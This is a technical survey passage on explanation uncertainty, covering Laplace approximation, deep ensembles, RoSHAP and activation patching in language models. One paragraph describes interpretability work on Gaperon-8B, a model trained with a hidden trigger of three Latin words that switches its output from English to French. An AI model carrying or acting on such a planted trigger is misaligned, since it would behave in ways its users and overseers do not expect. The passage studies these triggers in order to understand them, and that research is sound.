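The mean explanation does describe the average of the two models, which predicts $t$ and ignores distance. This holds for any explainer that is linear in the model, such as signed saliency, Integrated Gradients or SHAP with fixed replacement values. A company can therefore correctly report a score of 0 for distance if it uses the averaged prediction, but not if it uses only one of the models.

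Noise around the first model alone would give a mean near +1 with a small variance, which would hide the uncertainty about the sign. SHAP with conditional replacement would give both models the same scores, since they agree on every realistic trip.

### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. Its covariance is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, so a weight gets little noise if changing it would quickly increase the loss. The full matrix for a million weights has a trillion entries. Chen, Yu and colleagues therefore estimate only its diagonal $F$, from squared gradients, and set

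$$\Sigma^{-1}=sF+\lambda I,$$

where $\lambda$ comes from the prior and $s$ is a scale factor. Each weight then has independent Gaussian noise with its own variance.

Discarding the rest of the matrix can cause large errors. In the example with a correlation of 0.95, the diagonal version makes the variance of the sum of the coefficients almost twice too large and the variance of the difference 20 times too small. If the tester then shrinks the noise until the variance of the sum is right, the variance of the difference is 39 times too small.

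Something similar may have happened in practice. The standard approximation has $s=1$, but Chen, Yu and colleagues needed $s=1.75\times10^{10}$ to make the sampled networks' confidence match that observed on validation data. A companion paper, *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (Chen, Yu and Muttaqi, 2026), used $10^{11}$. These values divide the standard deviation of a weight's noise by up to 130,000 and 320,000, respectively. The amount of noise therefore reflects the tuning target more than the posterior.

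Chen, Yu and colleagues also prove a bound that separates two kinds of error. Let $P_x$ be the explanation distribution under the exact posterior and $Q_x$ the one under the approximation. If a score has a range of width $D$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its average over $S$ sampled models differs from its mean under $P_x$ by at most

$$W_1(P_x,Q_x)+D\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2S}} .$$

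The first term is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It measures the error of the posterior approximation and doesn't shrink with more samples. In the two-model example, noise around the first model alone leaves half the probability 2 units from where it should be, so this term is 1 and sampling more networks can't correct the sign.

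The second term is sampling error. An occlusion score for a class probability lies between −1 and 1, so $D=2$. With $\delta=0.05$, the term is 0.27 for 100 models but 1.21 for five, which is too large to guarantee much. The first term is usually unknown, because computing it requires the exact posterior.

ReLU networks with similar weights can have different attributions. Chen, Yu and colleagues bound the Wasserstein distance by pairing models from the two distributions. Each pair adds an amount proportional to the distance between the two models' weights where the attribution changes smoothly, or the attribution's full range where it may jump.

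### A test on power-grid disturbances

Both papers test networks that classify voltage disturbances in a power grid, such as sags (temporary drops) and spikes. The waveforms are synthetic, so the location of each disturbance is known. The researchers used the Jaccard index to compare that location with the time points that scored highest under occlusion. Besides the Laplace approximation, they tested deep ensembles of five networks trained with different seeds, and Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units at prediction time. The scores below are for the map averaged over all sampled models.

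| Method | Small network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Single trained model | 0.651 | 0.718 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.652 | 0.700 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.649 | 0.688 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.671 | 0.699 |

The ensemble was best on the small network but worse than the single model on the larger one. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi suggest that the ranking depends on the network and on their use of percentiles instead of means. Percentiles can't explain the change here because the table uses only means. The training data also differed, since only the first paper included measurement noise.

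The Laplace approximation did slightly better with percentiles than with means. At each time point, Chen, Yu and Muttaqi took the 5th percentile of the sampled models' scores, which is high only where nearly all of them give a high score. This put 69.1% of the total score inside the disturbance, compared with 67.1% for the single model. The comparison between methods is uneven, however, because they used 100 Laplace samples but only five ensemble members.

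A method can score high in these tests without approximating the explanation distribution well. If equally accurate networks rely on different parts of the waveform, the true average of their explanations is blurred and overlaps less with the disturbance. The Laplace samples may score well because their noise is tuned to keep the networks similar to the original.

Percentiles have the advantage of not assuming a Gaussian distribution. If all draws come from the same continuous distribution, the range of five draws contains a sixth with probability 4/6, whatever the distribution's shape. With 100 draws, the range from the 5th to the 95th smallest value contains a new draw 89% of the time. These probabilities apply only to new draws from the same approximation, so a band from one mode gives no information about the others.

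A single Gaussian mode in the weights can still produce several clusters of attributions if the noise crosses kinks. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi used k-means to divide 500 sampled explanations of one waveform into five groups. They describe the shift between the groups as gradual, and k-means always returns the requested number of groups, so this result isn't evidence of five separate modes.

The spread of the explanations may be more useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. On 104 windows of real grid recordings, the band from the 5th to the 95th percentile had an average width of 0.200, compared with 0.111 on synthetic data. A randomly chosen real window had a wider band than a randomly chosen synthetic one 73% of the time. The prediction's uncertainty distinguished them only 61% of the time. For synthetic waveforms with the wrong grid frequency, the prediction's uncertainty worked better and the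 band width performed close to chance.

### Attributions that are exactly zero

Refitting the model on resampled data shows how much the attributions depend on which rows happened to be in the dataset. *RoSHAP* (Xiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) draws rows with replacement, refits the model and computes SHAP scores for the rows left out. For each refit, it adds up each feature's absolute scores to get a total $U$.

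In tree models, $U$ can be exactly zero because the trees may never use a feature. Xiang and colleagues simulated 600 rows with 1,000 features, only ten of which were informative. Over 1,000 refits, the strongest informative feature never had a total of zero, but one weaker informative feature did in 37% of refits.

Suppose that the other 63% of that feature's totals follow a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2. The overall mean is then 0.63 and the standard deviation 0.51. A Gaussian with these values has its peak at 0.63, where there are few actual totals, and puts 11% of its probability below zero, which is impossible for a sum of absolute values. RoSHAP therefore treats the zeros separately and ranks features by

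$$(1-P_0)\,\frac{m^2}{s},$$

where $P_0$ is the share of zero totals, $m$ the median of the others and $s$ the standard deviation of all totals.

Xiang and colleagues nevertheless argue that $U$ is approximately Gaussian when there are many rows, so a few refits are enough to estimate its distribution. They use a version of the central limit theorem that requires the rows' scores to be independent and no row to dominate the variance. But the scores in a refit are not independent, because they all come from one model. If its trees ignore a feature, every row's score for that feature is zero. Each refit leaves out about 221 of the 600 rows. Even if their scores were independent, a total of zero in 37% of refits would mean that only about one row per refit had a non-zero score on average, and the sum would have far too few non-zero terms to be approximately Gaussian.

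The shared model is a problem even without zeros. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP score is its coefficient times the feature's deviation from its mean. $U$ is then roughly the absolute coefficient times a constant, so its distribution has the same shape as the absolute coefficient's, however many rows there are. The simulated totals looked Gaussian for two strong features, which is evidence about those features but not for the theorem.

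Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that the condition fails for their leukaemia data (72 patients and 7,129 gene measurements) because a few patients can dominate the variance. A small number of refits also gives a poor estimate of $P_0$. One informative feature had a total of zero in 7.2% of the 1,000 refits but in none of a separate set of ten. At that rate, a set of ten refits would contain no zeros 47% of the time.

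### What each method can find

The range of estimates across refits can also exclude the true value. Marx and colleagues generated data in which only one of two highly correlated features affected the outcome. They fitted a linear model to 100 subsamples, and the fits consistently underestimated that feature's importance, probably because all the subsamples came from one dataset and shared its chance errors.

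One alternative is to take every model whose training loss is within a fixed margin of the best, and report the lowest and highest scores among them. The margin is set so that these models include the true one with a chosen probability, provided the model class contains it. This amounts to an adversarial perturbation of the parameters. The intervals tend to be wide, but in practice the search can miss the extremes, which makes the reported interval too narrow.

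| Method | Main cost | Variation it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| NoiseGrad | about 10 explanations per input | small changes to one trained model |
| Laplace approximation | one pass over the training data, then 20–100 explanations per input | changes to one trained model that the data allow |
| Deep ensemble | one training run per network | solutions that depend on the random seed |
| Refitting on resampled data | one training run per refit | effects of which rows are in the data |
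| Search for near-optimal models | several training runs per score | extreme scores that still fit the data |

For the larger power-grid network, the Laplace approximation took less than two minutes to fit on a graphics processor. Explaining one waveform with 100 samples then took 12.8 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 0.13 seconds for a single explanation. An ensemble of five models takes more computation to train but needs only five explanations per waveform, so it can need less computation overall if the tester has many waveforms to explain.

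A smaller ensemble is more likely to miss a mode. If a fifth of training runs end in a certain mode, an ensemble of five networks misses it 33% of the time and an ensemble of 20 misses it 1% of the time. Adding small noise to a single network in another mode never reaches it, however many samples the tester draws. Adding local noise to each member of an ensemble requires no further training and shows how much of the variance lies within modes and how much lies between them.

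## Noise in language models' inputs and activations

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and convert each token into a vector called an embedding. Typing and wording errors replace, add or remove whole tokens. Adding Gaussian noise to an embedding doesn't reproduce these errors, because the resulting vector almost always belongs to no token.

### Typos, synonyms and paraphrases

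*Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) tests language models with three realistic perturbations: synonyms, paraphrases written by another model, and swapped letters combined with deleted words. A typo or synonym leaves most embeddings unchanged and moves the others far, so it resembles impulse noise more than Gaussian noise.

These perturbations also make attributions harder to compare. A misspelt word can split into several tokens, which changes the number of scores, and a deleted word has no score. A tester can add up the scores of each word's tokens and compare only the words that appear in both versions. For paraphrases, the tester has to match passages by meaning or compare larger units.

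*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) attributes a language model's safety failures to particular turns of a conversation and to shorter spans of text. To test robustness, it paraphrased every user turn, left the model's replies unchanged, and compared the attributions with labels for the correct evidence. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 61.9 to 46.9 for turns (95% confidence interval for the change, −21.5 to −8.9) and from 91.4 to 88.0 for spans (−6.7 to 0.0). Paraphrasing clearly made the turn attributions less accurate, but the evidence that it affected the span attributions is borderline.

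*Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) reports a stability score for SHAP explanations of three sentiment classifiers (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT). In all 12 comparisons, paraphrased texts scored 9% to 23% lower than the originals. But the originals scored only 0.006 to 0.22, so the score doesn't simply compare a text with its own paraphrase. A 10% fall in the score therefore doesn't mean the attributions changed by 10%.

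*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) found that token rankings stayed similar under paraphrase, on average, and that the top five tokens overlapped heavily. The paper cautions that stable rankings can hide redundancy. For example, if a prompt states the same fact twice, an explainer may split the credit between the two statements in every paraphrase, so that each looks less important than the fact itself.

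Most of the evidence on typos and deleted words concerns the model's answers rather than explanations of them. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, tested five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Deleting words or replacing them with function words reduced accuracy most, shuffling letters within words reduced it less, and inserting irrelevant sentences had the smallest effect. The soft-stability tests on RoBERTa also checked the model's predictions and did not recompute attributions.

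Garg and Beck's results show where a linear approximation fails. They moved the model's internal activation from its clean value towards its corrupted value and compared the change in output with a first-order prediction. A quarter of the way along, the prediction was close, though its error was twice as large for prompts that the model got wrong as for prompts that it got right. At the full distance, this ratio was about four. They attribute the increase to curvature, but a purely quadratic response would give the same ratio at every distance, so higher-order terms must contribute too. This is a practical problem for text, because a tester can shrink Gaussian noise until first-order propagation works but can't shrink the deletion of a word in the same way.

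### Activation patching

Activation patching scores a model's internal components instead of its inputs. It takes three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Corrupt the prompt so that the model no longer favours "Paris", and run it again.
3. Repeat the corrupted run with one activation restored to its clean value.

If $m$ measures the model's preference for the right answer, the score of the restored component is

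$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{corrupt}}}{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{corrupt}}}.$$

A common choice for $m$ is the logit difference, the raw score of "Paris" minus that of a wrong answer such as "Rome". If it is 4 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, patching the component recovers 40% of the drop. This percentage depends by definition on the corruption used, much as Integrated Gradients depends on its baseline.

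Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used Gaussian noise to find where GPT-2 XL processes facts. They added noise with three times the standard deviation of the embeddings to the embeddings of each fact's subject (such as "The Eiffel Tower"), ten times for each of 1,000 facts. The average probability of the right answer fell from 27.0% to 8.47%. Restoring the activation at the subject's last token helped most, on average, around layer 15, where it raised the probability to 15.0%, recovering about 35% of the drop.

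Noise of this size is about three times as long as the embedding, but the subject may still be recoverable. GPT-2 XL's embeddings have 1,600 entries. If these were independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, two tokens would typically be $57\sigma$ apart. The noise would have to move an embedding more than $28\sigma$ towards another token to make that token the nearest, but the noise's standard deviation in that direction is only $3\sigma$. A simple search for the nearest token would therefore almost always recover the original. Real embeddings are correlated, which reduces the margin. Even so, the model probably fails at least partly because it wasn't trained on such vectors, rather than because the noise removed the information.

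### Gaussian noise against token replacement

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this noise with token replacement, which swaps the subject for a similar one, such as "The Colosseum". They used 145 pairs of factual prompts and restored five neighbouring feed-forward layers at a time. Gaussian noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL, but token replacement did not. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, token replacement gave sharper peaks.

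Their second main task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Earlier researchers had identified the attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, that GPT-2 small uses to answer "Mary". Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" in 500 prompts, either with noise or by changing it to "Mary". They counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. Measured by the probability of the right name, the results were:

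| Type of head | In the known circuit | Found with noise | Found with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative name mover | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Duplicate token | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Induction | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Each method found six of the 13 heads, but not the same six. The methods also found different heads when Zhang and Nanda used the logit difference or the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

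Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal operation as well as removing information. Name mover heads copy the name they attend to, and on clean prompts they gave the right name 58% of their attention. Token replacement preserved this pattern with the names exchanged. Under noise, the heads gave one name 26% of their attention and the other 21%. Restoring the S-inhibition heads, which guide the name movers, recovered the full logit difference after token replacement but only 49% of it after noise. They therefore recommend token replacement wherever a suitable substitute exists.

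However, the smaller peak under token replacement isn't necessarily more accurate. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that replacing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden can't reveal components that only detect that the name is a political leader's, because both prompts name one. Noise can disrupt that information too, so patching measures different things under the two corruptions.

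If embeddings are independent, the standard noise is also about 2.1 times as long as the change from one token to another. Matching the lengths would mean cutting the noise by more than half, but Heimersheim and Nanda note that the model can still give the right answer even when the noise is only slightly weaker. A random perturbation may therefore do much less damage than a token change of the same length.

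### What newer studies use

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, the sets of connections a model uses for a task. Each prompt has a fixed counterfactual version, so patched components only take values that the model would produce on a real prompt. The *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describe a competition that used the same prompt pairs.

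Mueller and colleagues compared counterfactual prompts with average activations as ways of finding circuits, but didn't test Gaussian noise. When they used a fast gradient-based version of patching, counterfactual prompts did better in all 11 combinations of model and task. On GPT-2 small's name task, the distance between the circuit's behaviour and the whole model's was 0.03 with counterfactual prompts and 0.29 with averages. But the benchmark also uses counterfactual prompts to calculate that distance, which favours circuits found in the same way. On a model trained to contain a known circuit, average activations did slightly better at ranking the true connections above the others (0.78 against 0.73, where 1 is perfect).

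Researchers still use Gaussian noise. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) adds noise whose standard deviation is three times that of the embeddings and averages over ten draws, as Meng and colleagues did. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the same noise level on four models that fill in masked tokens, and again locates factual recall at the subject's last token in the early-to-middle layers. Gradient-based attribution and disabling feed-forward layers both pointed to the same place, so this location doesn't seem to be an artefact of the noise. Other studies avoid noise. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) substitutes average embeddings, and *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) replaces words, for example "apple" with "ada" in a letter-counting task.

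*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers had trained it to switch from English to French after three specific Latin words. The researchers replaced the embeddings of these words with either Gaussian noise or the embeddings of common English words. They then restored the last token's activation in one layer at a time, using 30 prompts and five draws per prompt. At layers 7, 15 and 31, recovery with the two replacements differed by no more than about 3 percentage points. At layer 3, recovery was 1% with noise and 47% with English words.

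Their explanation is that noise at the other trigger positions prevents the next few layers from using the restored activation. They conclude that noise can inflate recovery figures while preserving the structure of the circuit, but at layer 3 noise gave a much lower figure than token replacement. With noise, most of the signal seems to reach the last token around layers 4 and 5, whereas with English words as replacements, almost half seems to be there already at layer 3. Noise and token replacement therefore still give different results on this newer model, but only in the early layers.

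The amount of noise matters as well as its type. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) varied the amplitude of Gaussian embedding noise from 0.01 to 5 and found that the circuits located in GPT-2 small changed with the amplitude. The overlap between circuits varied most at an amplitude of about 0.2.

They also measured how much circuits overlap when the prompts change, using GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama. The average Jaccard index was 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts and 0.56 when they resampled the dataset. This suggests that the choice of prompts matters more than their wording, although the paraphrase average leaves out one of the three tasks. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), changing the places and objects in the name-completion prompts reduced the average effect of removing an internal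 feature from 0.89 to 0.79 logits. The model's preference for the right name also fell, from 3.73 to 3.47 logits, so the effect was nearly the same as a share of that preference. The effect rose for some features and fell for others.

### Random directions inside the network

Other experiments add noise directly to activations. Isotropic noise, which is equally likely to point in any direction, is a weak baseline because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Covariance-matched noise has the same variances and correlations as real activations.

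If an output's sensitivity to the $d$ entries of an activation is $g$, and the activations have covariance $\Sigma$, the mean squared change from covariance-matched noise divided by that from isotropic noise of the same mean squared length is

$$\frac{d\;g^\top\Sigma g}{\lVert g\rVert^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)} .$$

The ratio of the effect of covariance-matched noise to that of isotropic noise is $d$ times the share of the activations' total variance that lies along $g$. In GPT-2 small, where $d = 768$, covariance-matched noise has 38 times the effect of isotropic noise if that share is 5%, but only 0.38 times the effect if it is 0.05%. Covariance-matched noise is therefore stronger only if the model relies on directions in which its activations vary a lot.

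Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found that perturbing activations in a covariance-matched direction changes the model's predictions more, on average, than an isotropic perturbation of the same length. They perturbed activations at layer 6 of GPT-2 small for about 2 million tokens and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions before and after. For the covariance-matched direction, they took the difference between two random draws from a distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations.

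Taking the difference between two draws avoids a flaw in earlier baselines. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), for example, moves each activation towards a random point with matched mean and covariance. That move also subtracts part of the original activation, and Lee and Heimersheim found that directions that include this subtraction had a larger effect.

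A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation as a combination of a few learned features. Replacing the activation with this approximation had changed GPT-2's predictions much more than an isotropic perturbation of the same length, and researchers called the errors pathological. Lee and Heimersheim found that covariance-matched noise generally had effects similar to those of the replacement, although the agreement varied between layers. Much of the apparent anomaly therefore came from using isotropic noise as the baseline. Similarly, moving an activation along any of the autoencoders' features had more effect than isotropic noise, but not always more than covariance-matched noise.

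The comparison can also depend on the perturbation's length. For autoencoders trained to preserve the model's predictions, moving an activation in the direction of the approximation error had little effect up to a length of about 50, but the effect grew rapidly beyond that. For scale, two real activations at this layer are 82 apart on average.

Lee and Heimersheim also tested whether the shape of the noise distribution matters when the covariance is the same. They replaced the Gaussian draws with real activations, which aren't Gaussian, and the average effect hardly changed. But the test used the difference between two independent activations, which has no skewness and only half their excess kurtosis, so it couldn't reveal an effect of skewness and was less sensitive to heavy tails. Subtracting the average activation from a single activation would preserve both.
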